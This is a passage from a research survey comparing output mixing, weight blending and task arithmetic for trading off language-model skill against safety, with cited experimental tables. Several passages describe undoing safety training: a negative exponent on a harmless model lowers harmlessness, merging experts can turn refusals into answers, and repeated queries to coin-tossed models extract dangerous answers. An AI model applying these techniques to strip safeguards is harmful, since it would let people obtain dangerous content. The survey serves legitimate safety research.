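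The method reduces the error by writing several drafts at once, usually ten. It reweights each draft after every step to correct for the token-by-token rule, and occasionally replaces low-weight drafts with copies of better ones. With enough drafts, the results approach the exact whole-answer mix. In tests on tasks such as school mathematics and database queries, the product usually did better than averaging probabilities, and closer approximations of the product mostly had higher accuracy. The best method overall was even stricter than the product, giving each answer the lower of the two models' probabilities before rescaling. These tests don't measure a trade-off with safety, because all the models had the same goal.

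### Tests of mixing while the model writes

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, uses the token-by-token rule but picks the highest-scoring token at each step instead of drawing one at random. In the three-answer example, it would always produce the careful answer, although that is not the most likely answer for either specialist.

They tested it on the helpfulness, harmlessness and humour checkpoints, whose blended weights had scored below the chord. The table shows the total reward, weighted by each objective's importance. The scores for a random choice follow from those of the three checkpoints, each chosen with probability proportional to its objective's importance.

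| Importance (helpful, harmless, humour) | Random choice of checkpoint | Blended weights | Mixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Equal | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

Across ten such balances, mixing outputs did better than blending weights at seven and better than random choice at nine. At the three where blending weights did better, helpfulness had an importance of at least 0.4. When the rewards had equal importance, mixing outputs scored only 0.15 on helpfulness, less than half the score of random choice, so mixing outputs can also fall below the chord on an individual reward.

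Multi-objective decoding generally balanced the quality and faithfulness of Reddit summaries better than retraining did, but it was worse at balancing harmlessness and humour. If the specialists were ideal and the mixing exact, no retrained model could have a higher penalised score. Retraining's advantage on harmlessness and humour therefore suggests that imperfect specialists or decoding token by token made the method perform worse, unless the retrained models drifted further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not measure this drift for their method because it doesn't sample its answers.

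The mix can still be close to the best possible when the specialists are imperfect. If each specialist's log-probability for every answer is within L of the ideal, the average of their log-probabilities is off by at most L, and so is the log of the rescaling constant. The mix's log-probabilities are therefore off by at most 2L, and its penalised score is within 2βL of the best possible. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound. The condition is demanding, however, because L must also bound the error on answers that the model almost never gives, and training does little to constrain their probabilities.

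Mixing outputs also works for models of different sizes, provided they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion weights and two general models with 13 billion, one of them trained for safety. With an exponent of 0.75 on the coding model, the mix beat that model on all four tests. The mix scored 45.1 on coding, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and its toxicity was 0.58, compared with 5. With nearly equal exponents, toxicity was almost zero, but the coding score fell to 22.0, below that of every model in the mix.

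Liu and colleagues tested the single-reward case, mixing the reference model with one trained model. They trained a summarising model at β = 0.1, used mixing to imitate penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained a separate model at each strength. A larger language model, used as a judge, rated the mixed and retrained models similarly, even at k = 10, where the reference model's exponent is −9. Results from both sets also showed that the original penalty had been too strong. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave higher probability to the summaries that people preferred. On this measure, the gap between mixing and retraining grew as k rose above 1.

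When asked for help making a fake credit card, a chat model gave instructions at k = 0 and warned against the idea at k = 1. At k = 10 it still warned against it, but its sentences were starting to break down. An investor who borrows to buy ten times as much of a fund gets exactly ten times the excess return. With models, raising k also multiplies any error in the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

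Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the mix to find a promising penalty and then retraining one model with it. When they retrained the chat model with twice the original penalty, its conversation score barely changed, from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, and it was better at mathematics.

Later work treats multi-objective decoding as a standard baseline. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which steers models as they generate text, compares against it, rewarded soups and retraining on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) also sets the balance between objectives during generation, but selects answers by comparing them instead of maximising a score. It reports a combined score of 0.797 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 0.750 for the best of five other methods, with fewer refusals and 47% less toxicity. This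 is evidence that better decoding rules are possible, but a single combined score can't show whether any of them traces the frontier.

Easy control over the balance also makes misuse easier. Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model an exponent of 5 and a harmless one an exponent of −4, the equivalent of a short position in the harmless model. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while helpfulness hardly changed. Blending the models' weights with the same coefficients produced a single repeated word. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which describes another way to combine expert models without retraining, warns that anyone who has the experts could easily turn refusals into answers.

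### What averaging the weights approximates

To see how close blending weights comes to the product, let z(θ) be the logit of some token, let d = θ₂ − θ₁, and expand z around the blend θ(λ). The first-order terms cancel, because the blend is the weighted average of the two checkpoints. This leaves

(1−λ)z(θ₁) + λz(θ₂) − z(θ(λ)) ≈ ½λ(1−λ) d'Gd,

where G is the matrix of second derivatives of z. If the logits are linear in the weights between the two checkpoints, G is zero, and blending weights is the same as multiplying next-token probabilities. Otherwise the error grows with the square of the distance between the checkpoints.

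The same expansion works for the probabilities, so a weight blend of two very close checkpoints also approximates a coin toss between them. The blend is nearer to the product if the logits are closer to linear in the weights than the probabilities are, which the closeness of the checkpoints doesn't guarantee.

The two-layer network that Shi and colleagues used as a counterexample is far from linear. An equal blend of two of its checkpoints gives each favoured answer a logit of 1/4, whereas the product would give 1/2, so blending produces the right compromise in a weaker form.

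For ordinary networks, the expansion supports weight blending better than the earlier argument from closeness did. If each specialist has reached its ideal probabilities, each penalised score falls below its maximum by β times the KL divergence from that specialist. Near the specialists, this divergence is approximately quadratic, and its curvature is the Fisher matrix of the model's own probabilities. Two nearby specialists have nearly the same Fisher matrix, so the efficient path between them is nearly straight, as it is for portfolios. The blend's logits are off by an amount proportional to the square of the distance between the specialists. The resulting loss is proportional to the fourth power of that distance, while the scores being traded shrink only with the square. Halving the distance therefore cuts the loss, as a share of the trade, to about a quarter, whereas in the earlier example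 with two weights this share stayed at 9%.

This argument holds only if small changes in the weights change the logits roughly in proportion, and in the two-layer counterexample they don't. It also doesn't cover harm that the penalised rewards don't measure.

Experiments don't consistently favour blending logits over blending weights. Blending weights gave worse results when Liu and colleagues combined the chat model with its reference model, and also in the captioning test by Rame and colleagues. It did not give worse results in the traffic simulator SAGE.

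### Tossing a coin between models

An operator can match the chord by picking one of the two models at random for each question and letting it write the whole answer. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) analyse this kind of choice for a machine that acts for two people with different goals. If the machine picks a policy at random at the start and keeps to it, each person's expected payoff is the weighted average of their payoffs from the separate policies.

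Unlike the product formula, the result for mixing output probabilities holds for any score that is an average over answers, including the rate of answers that people judge harmful, regardless of how the models were trained. Only one model has to run for each answer.

Averaging the models' next-token probabilities at every step differs from mixing their probabilities for whole answers, because tokens in a single answer can come from different models. In tests by Chan and colleagues, existing methods that average at each step scored below the average accuracy of the two models.

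For an investor, tossing a coin between two funds is a poor substitute for blending them. Both give the same expected return, but a blend's variance is at most the average of the two funds' variances. The coin toss's variance equals that average if the funds have the same expected return and exceeds it otherwise.

Random choice also makes the set of attainable scores convex. Suppose an operator has three models:

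| Model | Harmful answers | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 40 |
| Middle | 4% | 70 |
| Bold | 16% | 80 |

If the limit on harmful answers is 10%, the best choice is to use the middle and bold models equally often, which gives an average skill of 75. If the limit is 2.5%, the best choice is to use the cautious and middle models equally often, which gives an average skill of 55. With a single limit on harm, the best mix never needs more than two models, however many are available, because the frontier consists of straight edges that each join two models.

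Two-fund separation fails here because the pair of models to mix changes along the frontier. Mixing the cautious and bold models up to the 10% limit gives a skill of only 64, so a mix of two efficient models can be inefficient. The same happens with portfolios when short sales aren't allowed, and investors also have to mix neighbouring funds.

Meeting the 10% limit means sending half of all questions to a model that gives harmful answers 16% of the time. This may be acceptable for mild harms such as rudeness, where the total number of harmful answers matters, but is much harder to accept when a single answer could do great damage.

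Suppose that, for some dangerous request, the helpful model gives the dangerous answer half the time and the harmless model gives it once in a million times. Choosing between the models by a fair coin toss gives it 25% of the time. The half-and-half product gives it only about 0.1% of the time, because the harmless model's very low probability pulls the product down. Someone who asked ten times would have a 94% chance of getting the dangerous answer from the coin toss, but only about a 1% chance from the product.

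The operator could toss the coin once per user instead of once per question. Users could then no longer switch models by asking again, but half of them would always get the more harmful model, and the rest could try to get it by opening a new account.

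## What has been measured when skill and safety are blended

An operator cares less about reward scores than about how many exam questions or coding problems a model gets right and how many dangerous requests it fulfils. In several experiments that measure skill and safety directly, blends did very well, and some beat one or both of the models that went into them. But beating those models doesn't establish that a blend is efficient, and few of these experiments compare blends with models retrained on several mixtures of skill and safety data.

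### Recovering forgotten skills

Training a model on human preferences can make it worse at things it could do before, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the lost skills by blending the weights from before and after preference training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to earn a higher reward for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Blends with λ between 0 and 1 gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small adapter.

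Their explanation uses a simplified network that relies on n features of its input, each of which fails with probability p. Two such networks share n₀ of their features. Averaging them helps more when their tasks are similar than when the tasks are unrelated, and the difference is

F(√2(1−p)n/√(n + n₀)) − F((1−p)√n),

where F is an increasing function. If the networks share all their features, the difference is zero. If they share none, the first expression is √2 times the second, as if one network had twice as many features to rely on.

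Lin and colleagues reasoned that different tasks look most alike in a network's early layers, which handle basic properties of words. They divided the 26 layers into three groups and blended only the first, keeping the preference-trained weights in the other two. This improved both the reward and the other skills. They then searched for the proportion in each group that gave the highest reward while holding the average proportion fixed. These uneven blends had better trade-offs than plain blends, which use one proportion for every layer, so some of the plain blends were inefficient. The quadratic theory predicts this when two objectives depend on different layers. Using six or nine groups helped slightly less than using three, probably because the search began to overfit the reward.

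The method also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger chat model. With an average proportion of 0.2, an uneven blend raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Neither the win rate nor the reward measures harm separately, so these results are mostly about forgetting.

### Task skill against harmful answers

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested whether blending could restore that safety. They took three chat models that already refused most dangerous requests and fine-tuned each one for reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools. They then blended each tuned model with its original at λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and kept the blend with the highest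 skill on held-out examples. An automatic classifier judged the models' answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 dangerous requests.

These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Skill means accuracy on the reasoning and coding tasks, and similarity to reference answers on the other two.

| Task | Original: skill, harmful answers | Tuned: skill, harmful answers | Blend: skill, harmful answers |
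|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 52.4, 0.00% | 57.1, 30.06% | 57.4, 0.32% |
| Reasoning | 61.3, 0.00% | 67.8, 4.25% | 69.2, 0.64% |
| Coding | 71.6, 0.00% | 74.2, 2.25% | 75.3, 0.71% |
| Software tools | 89.8, 0.00% | 89.9, 0.83% | 92.7, 0.77% |

On the medical task, blending removed about 99% of the harmful answers without any loss of skill. Across the three models and four tasks, the blend beat the tuned model on both skill and AdvBench in nine of the twelve cases, but some of the margins were tiny. On the software tools task, the share of harmful answers fell from 0.83% to 0.77%, or one fewer harmful answer in 1,560.

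Farn and colleagues chose λ for skill alone, so the safety of the chosen blend was partly luck. On the medical task, they also tried two other merging methods, which produced slightly more skilled versions of Llama-3. An engineer who looked only at the medical scores would have preferred these versions, but they gave harmful answers to a second set of dangerous requests about 24% of the time, compared with 4% for the plain blend.

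Farn and colleagues compared the blends with models trained using dropout or weight decay, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, but not with models retrained on a mixture of task and safety data. On Gemma-2-2B, the dropout model had a medical score of 56.3, while the best blend scored 52.4. The dropout model also gave more harmful answers, 3.6% against 1.2%, so neither model was better on both measures. Still, the blends apparently couldn't match the dropout model's medical score, so they didn't cover all the available trade-offs.

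### What beating an endpoint means

An endpoint that a blend beats on both axes wasn't efficient, as with the *ava* checkpoint for image generation, so the experiment doesn't test whether blends of two efficient models are also efficient.

A blend that beats one of its endpoints can still be inefficient, as the earlier example with three uncorrelated assets shows. Putting all the money into the first asset gives an expected return of 1 and a variance of 1. Moving half of it to the third asset gives an expected return of 2 and a variance of 0.5, which is better on both counts. But an equal split among all three assets has the same expected return of 2 and a variance of only 0.333.

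Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found many blends that beat an endpoint. They blended base models, which have only been pre-trained, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. They focused on calibration. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident in its answers is right about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning badly damages calibration. On a set of difficult science questions, it raised the average confidence of Gemma 3 models from around 40% to over 90% without a comparable gain in accuracy.

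Hu and colleagues tested λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They mostly blended along an arc, as WARP does, although straight-line blends of Gemma 3 12B scored almost the same. The table shows some of that model's results. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. ToxiGen tests for hateful content, and a higher score means a safer model.

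| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, λ = 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| Blend, λ = 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, λ = 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Both blends beat the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro and calibration, and the half-and-half blend scores higher on MMLU-Pro than either endpoint. On those two measures alone, the instruction-tuned model is inefficient. It is efficient when instruction following is also counted, because it follows instructions better than any of the blends. Larger Gemma models gained more from blending, and the best blends of the 12B and 27B models scored over four points higher on MMLU-Pro than their instruction-tuned versions.

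Blending did much worse on safety. Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two thirds of what instruction tuning had gained. This put the blend 24 points below the chord, which is 82.1 at λ = 0.9. Hu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 as a simple default for accuracy and calibration, but at that setting the ToxiGen score is practically the same as the base model's. They do warn users to test a blend's safety first.

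They also argue that blending adds no risk, since the base model is already public and any blend is at least as safe as the base. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, because the blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.3. The instruction-tuned version scored 82.8.

On a separate test of hazardous knowledge, where higher accuracy counts as more dangerous, the Gemma blends scored between 57.2 and 58.8, while both endpoints scored about 56. These small increases may have the same cause as the gains on MMLU-Pro. A blend that recalls facts better will probably also recall more of the dangerous ones, so the same change can raise measured capability and lower measured safety.

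### Adding changes instead of averaging them

Averaging two models weakens the fine-tuning of both. An engineer can avoid this by adding both sets of changes to the starting model at full strength. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call this MergeAlign. If θ is the starting model, θ_d an expert in some field and θ_a a model trained to be safe, the result is

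θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ) = θ_d + θ_a − θ.

In portfolio terms, this means holding one unit of each fund and shorting one unit of the starting model. The short position makes it extrapolation, though Thakkar and colleagues describe it as interpolating between the two sets of changes. Lowering either coefficient below 1 made the results worse.

They tested the method on versions of Llama-3-8B specialised in medicine and finance, with Meta's own instruction-tuned version as the safe model. They also tried blending along an arc, and applying two kinds of preference training, DPO and ORPO, to the specialised models. The safety column is the percentage of safe answers to human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

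| Medical model | Medical tests | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61.4 | 29.7 |
| Safe model | 58.1 | 98.8 |
| Blend, 30% safe model | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Blend, 70% safe model | 61.7 | 88.5 |
| Blend with proportions varying by layer | 62.2 | 92.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 |
| Expert after DPO | 59.5 | 39.6 |

Both blends with a single proportion beat the expert on medicine as well as safety, so the expert was inefficient. The blend whose proportions varied by layer beat both single-proportion blends. Lin and colleagues found the same advantage for uneven blends with different models and tests, which makes it more likely that using a single λ for the whole network gives up some capability or safety.

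MergeAlign scored about one point lower in medicine than the best blend and six points higher in safety. It was also far safer than the models with extra preference training, but that comparison is uneven because the ORPO and DPO runs trained only a small adapter on 7,000 examples, while MergeAlign had the benefit of all the safety training Meta had given its model. Training all the weights with ORPO raised the share of safe answers on a second test from 81.5% to 89.6%, still well below MergeAlign's 99.7%, and lowered the medical score to 58.6.

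In finance, MergeAlign's average score of 74.1 was close to the expert's 74.5, but the merged model lost seven points on answering questions about financial reports and gained nine on judging whether financial news was positive. The method preserved most of a coding expert's skill and made the model safer. With a mathematics expert, it reduced both skill and safety.

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Merge to Learn* to teach a model to refuse. They trained Llama 2 7B on a broad collection of instructions to make a general model, and separately trained the original Llama 2 on about 66,000 pairs of dangerous prompts and refusals. They then added a fraction ω of the second model's weight changes to the general model, without removing any of the general training.

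They suggest setting ω to the size of the new dataset divided by the size of the general one, here 0.24. This raised the model's safety score from 50.3 to 89.3 and left its general skills almost unchanged, at 50.3 compared with 49.9. The main drawback was exaggerated refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The merged model answered 90% of such requests, down from 99% for the general model.

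Morrison and colleagues also tried plain interpolation, which replaces a share ω of the general training with refusal training, whereas adding the changes keeps the general training at full strength. Interpolation produced strong refusal skills too, but lost much more general skill and refused more harmless requests. This isn't surprising, since a model that has only learned to refuse is a poor endpoint.

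Task arithmetic, which adds scaled weight changes to a base model, also did best in the broadest test of merging, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025). The study compared six methods across four model families, with twelve fine-tuned checkpoints for each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and every checkpoint in the merge. The other five methods, which use more elaborate ways to reduce conflicts between checkpoints, gave no such gains and made performance worse without careful tuning.

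Beating every checkpoint is a much harder test than beating the chord, so a merge that fails it can still be useful. But the result suggests that the blends that beat both parents in smaller experiments benefited from well-chosen parents. Farn et al. and Hu et al. blended each model with an earlier version of itself. Checkpoints that different people trained for different purposes are less likely to improve each other.

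### Comparisons with retrained models

Morrison and colleagues also retrained from the pre-trained model on five mixtures of the general and refusal data, and compared the best of these models with the best of five merges. When they judged the models by general skill and safety, the retrained model was better on both by less than half a point. The merged model took 517 training steps, about 4% of the 12,311 steps for the five retrained models.

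Morrison and colleagues also chose the best models by safety and willingness to answer harmless requests. The retrained model scored about 94 on safety but answered only 60% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The merged model scored about 87 and answered 93%. Neither is better on both measures, although many developers would accept seven points less safety for 33 points more willingness. In a third approach, they continued training the general model on refusals, which made it almost perfectly safe but left it answering only 15% of these requests.

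The reported advantage of merging, 30–80% fewer exaggerated refusals, corresponds to the differences in percentage points between the merged model and the other two. All five retrained mixtures may have contained too many refusals, and a mixture with fewer might have matched the merged model. Five mixtures also give only a very rough estimate of the frontier that retraining can reach.

Combining several skills can also cause damage that a two-axis plot wouldn't show. When Morrison and colleagues added coding and refusal skills together, the model's score for understanding scientific papers fell from 27.8 to 18.8. Adding either skill alone lowered it by at most three points.

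Retraining did better against plain blending in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness is mostly skill at mathematics, coding and exam questions. Harmlessness is the average of a safety test and a test of whether a model refuses too much. Yang and colleagues trained five checkpoints on data for different objectives or pairs of objectives, and merged them in various ways. They also trained single models on three mixtures of all the data. Each cell in the table lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in that order.

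| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8, 53.5, 59.1 | 41.7, 62.2, 76.4 |
| Rewarded soups | 59.9, 57.6, 70.5 | 42.2, 60.7, 77.0 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4, 55.6, 73.2 | 42.5, 62.1, 78.6 |
| RESM, a more complex merge | 59.6, 58.2, 79.6 | 43.2, 61.5, 82.3 |

On Mistral, the best data mixture beat rewarded soups on all three objectives, so the rewarded-soups blend was inefficient. On Llama-3, rewarded soups scored higher on honesty, while the data mixture scored higher on helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues combine the three objectives into one average gain, which is 10.2% for the data mixture and 9.6% for rewarded soups. However, the two test scores behind the data mixture's harmlessness figure of 73.2 average 71.1. Recalculating from the individual tests reduces the data mixture's overall gain to about 8.8%, which would put rewarded soups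 slightly ahead.

Yang and colleagues' RESM does much more than linear interpolation. It breaks each checkpoint's changes into separate directions, layer by layer, and reduces the overlap between checkpoints before adding them up. It was much more harmless than the data mixtures, but less helpful than the best of them on Llama-3 and less honest on Mistral. The method RESM builds on also beat the data mixtures on average gain and did far better than task arithmetic. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, possibly because a single team trained all five of these checkpoints in the same way.

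At least one of the Llama-3 checkpoints was a poor endpoint for interpolation. The checkpoint trained only for harmlessness scored 60.1 on harmlessness, while the one trained for helpfulness scored 65.9 and was also more helpful and more honest. The harmlessness checkpoint did better on the safety test but refused many more innocent questions.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) made a much finer comparison with retraining, for writing style, in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*. They trained pairs of Llama-2-7b checkpoints at opposite extremes of sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humour, then blended each pair and trained a separate model on each corresponding mixture of the data. For example, a blend with λ = 0.3 had a counterpart trained on 30% formal and 70% informal text. A classifier then scored the writing from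 0 to 1.

The blends' scores changed smoothly with λ and differed from those of the retrained models by 0.051 on average. The difference was smallest for formality, at 0.006, and largest for humour, at 0.105. A method that mixes the models' outputs instead of their weights had an average error of 0.109. The blends also predicted ordinary text slightly better than the retrained models did, so blending hadn't damaged their general language ability.

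This is good evidence that λ can stand in for the proportions of a data mixture, but not that the blends are efficient, because formal and informal are opposite ends of one scale. A blend that is 30% formal is neither better nor worse than one that is 60% formal. With skill and safety, a blend could match the retrained model on one measure and score far lower on the other.

A full test would plot blends and retrained models on the same graph of skill and harm, at many balances between the two. Karouzos and Aletras came close to this, but measured helpfulness rather than skill. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) provide only the retrained models' results for such a graph, using three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B). They scored possible answers against a long list of criteria drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models,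 varied the weight given to fulfilling requests, and fine-tuned each model on the answers that scored highest.

As that importance rose, all three models became both more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of request left out of the training. Gaebler and colleagues didn't blend any of these models. Since all versions of a given model share a starting point, someone with its two most extreme versions could blend them without further training and see how close the blends come to the curve.

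### The measurements side by side

In each pair of scores below, the first measures skill and the second measures safety. The exception is Lin and colleagues, whose second score is the win rate against GPT-4. Higher is better for both scores. Where an experiment covered several models or tasks, the table gives results for one of them.

| Experiment | Endpoints | Proportions tried | Merged model | Compared with |
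|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, reading comprehension | After preference training: 37.5, 8.1 | 0.2 on average, varying by layer | 38.9, 9.3 | The endpoint after preference training |
| Farn and colleagues, medical advice | Original: 52.4, 100.0; tuned: 57.1, 69.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 57.4, 99.7 | Endpoints, dropout and weight decay |
| Hu and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | Base: 42.4, 43.2; instruction-tuned: 39.8, 86.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | At 0.5: 44.1, 43.3; at 0.9: 41.4, 58.2 | Endpoints only |
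| Thakkar and colleagues, medicine, blends | Expert: 61.4, 29.7; safe model: 58.1, 98.8 | 0.3 and 0.7 | At 0.3: 62.1, 79.4; at 0.7: 61.7, 88.5 | Endpoints, one ORPO run and one DPO run |
| Thakkar and colleagues, medicine, MergeAlign | As above | Both changes at full strength | 61.3, 98.3 | Endpoints, ORPO and DPO |
| Morrison and colleagues, general skills | General model: 49.9, 50.3; the other endpoint had learned only to refuse | 0.2 to 1.0, and 0.24 | At 0.24: 50.3, 89.3 | Models retrained on five data mixtures |
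| Yang and colleagues, rewarded soups on Mistral | Five checkpoints: 40.6 to 42.9, 72.4 to 82.9 | One blend reported | 42.2, 77.0 | Models retrained on three data mixtures |

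## Whether harm changes smoothly along the line, and how it is counted

The variance of a mix of two funds is a quadratic function of λ, so three measurements determine the whole curve. In the earlier example with three uncorrelated assets, the variance at λ = 0.25 can be calculated from the variances of the two funds and their half-and-half blend, and it is 0.365. Harm has no such formula, so an engineer who has tested blends at λ = 0.4 and 0.5 can't be sure how harmful the blend at 0.45 is. In several experiments, harm stayed level over a range of weights and then rose steeply.

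### Rankings and rescaling

A steep rise in harm doesn't by itself make a blend inefficient, because efficiency depends only on the order of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to the harm scores can add or remove a jump in the curve, but the same blends stay efficient, just as the same portfolios are efficient whether risk is measured by variance or standard deviation.

Suppose that moving from a safe checkpoint to a skilled one raises capability steadily from 60 to 80, while harm rises slowly from 1% to 5% at λ = 0.7, jumps to 20%, and then rises slowly to 30%. Each blend is more capable and more harmful than the ones before it, so none beats another on both measures. Only a comparison with a model off the line, such as a retrained one, could show that the blends are inefficient.

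Stretches where harm stays level undermine the line's efficiency more than jumps do. Suppose instead that harm is exactly 1% up to λ = 0.7 and exactly 30% beyond it. The blend at 0.7 has a capability of 74, compared with 60 for the safe checkpoint, and is no more harmful, so the safe checkpoint and every blend before 0.7 are inefficient. The blends beyond 0.7 are also inefficient, because they are as harmful as the skilled checkpoint and less capable. Only the blend at 0.7 and the skilled checkpoint can be efficient, and everything between them is inefficient, so closure fails. A cautious engineer would prefer the blend at 0.7, but overshooting λ even slightly would add 29 percentage points of harm.

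A smooth curve also isn't evidence that blends are efficient. For example, Dybvig and Ross's non-convex efficient sets don't depend on any jump in risk.

Harm may look constant along part of the line only because the test is coarse. Suppose a model can either refuse a dangerous request or comply, and the logit for refusing exceeds the logit for complying by 3 − 10λ. If the model always gives the likelier response, it refuses at every λ below 0.3 and complies at every λ above. If it samples its response, it complies 5% of the time at λ = 0, 27% at λ = 0.2 and 50% at λ = 0.3. A test that uses only the likelier response would therefore show no change between λ = 0 and 0.2, although the risk to an operator who samples responses has grown more than fivefold.

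Many tests have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 and count the answers below a cut-off as misaligned. Moving the cut-off can reverse which of two models has the higher misalignment rate. Suppose all of one model's answers score 60, while half of another's score 40 and half score 95. A cut-off of 50 gives rates of 0% and 50%, while a cut-off of 70 gives 100% and 50%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that, for four models and three tasks, varying the cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the rates but not the pattern from before to after fine-tuning. Neighbouring blends probably differ less than a model does before and after fine-tuning, so their order may depend more on the cut-off.

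### Average harm and worst-category harm

Measuring the worst category of harm instead of the average can also change which models are efficient. Suppose an engineer tests two blends on equal numbers of requests about private information and requests about weapons.

| Blend | Capability | Harmful answers, privacy | Harmful answers, weapons | Average | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 68 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
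| λ = 0.6 | 72 | 1% | 9% | 5% | 9% |

The blend at 0.6 is more capable than the blend at 0.4 and has lower average harm, so the blend at 0.4 is inefficient by that measure. But the blend at 0.4 is less harmful when harm is measured by the worst category, so neither blend is then better on both capability and harm. No increasing function of average harm could produce this change, because it would keep the two harm scores in the same order.

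The average also depends on how common each kind of request is. If fewer than three in eight requests were about privacy, the blend at 0.6 would be more harmful on average as well. An operator who expects attackers to look for the model's weakest point has more reason to measure harm by the worst category, which doesn't depend on the mix of requests.

The same choice matters in portfolio theory. Suppose an investor doesn't know which of two covariance matrices, Σ₁ or Σ₂, is correct. The average of the two variances is itself a variance with the matrix (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2, so an investor who minimises it still needs only two funds. An investor who guards against the larger variance has a harder problem. For each expected return, the best portfolio minimises

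w'[pΣ₁ + (1−p)Σ₂]w

for some p between 0 and 1, but p can change with the expected return. When it does, the efficient holdings generally leave the straight line and two funds are no longer enough. Both variances are perfectly smooth, and any blend's larger variance is still no worse than the chord. Two-fund separation can therefore fail because of how the investor counts risk, even when each risk is quadratic.

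### The safety basin

The best-known evidence on how harm changes as a model's weights change comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models. At each size, they gave the model 80 dangerous requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. Safety stayed level for small changes, then dropped sharply, almost like a step function. They call the level region a safety basin. They found it again with a different judge and a different set of requests, and it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of a model than in the 7-billion-weight version.

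They also interpolated between the base version of Llama 2 and its chat version. Safety stayed level around the chat model here too, so an engineer could apparently move some way towards the base model without losing refusals. In the earlier Gemma results, by contrast, moving a tenth of the way back lowered the score on a test for hateful content by 28 points. The models and tests were different, but a basin for refusals doesn't guarantee one for every kind of harm.

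A basin would help explain why some blends do so well. If harm is zero up to an edge and high beyond it, all blends before the edge beat the chord, and all those between the edge and the endpoint do worse. Testing a single blend could therefore make interpolation look excellent or terrible, depending on which side of the edge it falls. If capability also has a basin around the skilled checkpoint, and the two basins overlap on the line, blends in the overlap have the skill of one checkpoint and the safety of the other. Farn and colleagues' medical blend, which kept its skill and lost nearly all its harmful answers, would be consistent with this.

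The edge may be less sharp than it looks. Peng and colleagues tested 20 steps in each direction and always used the models' most likely next token, and both choices can make a gradual change look sudden. Zero harmful answers out of 80 is also consistent with a true rate of harmful answers of nearly 4%.

Peng and colleagues found that capability on three multiple-choice exams changed more gradually than safety, and sometimes peaked slightly away from the original weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that capability had basins too when they marked each generated answer right or wrong. The curve was smooth when they instead used the probabilities the model gave to answers. They attribute their disagreement with Peng and colleagues to this difference in scoring.

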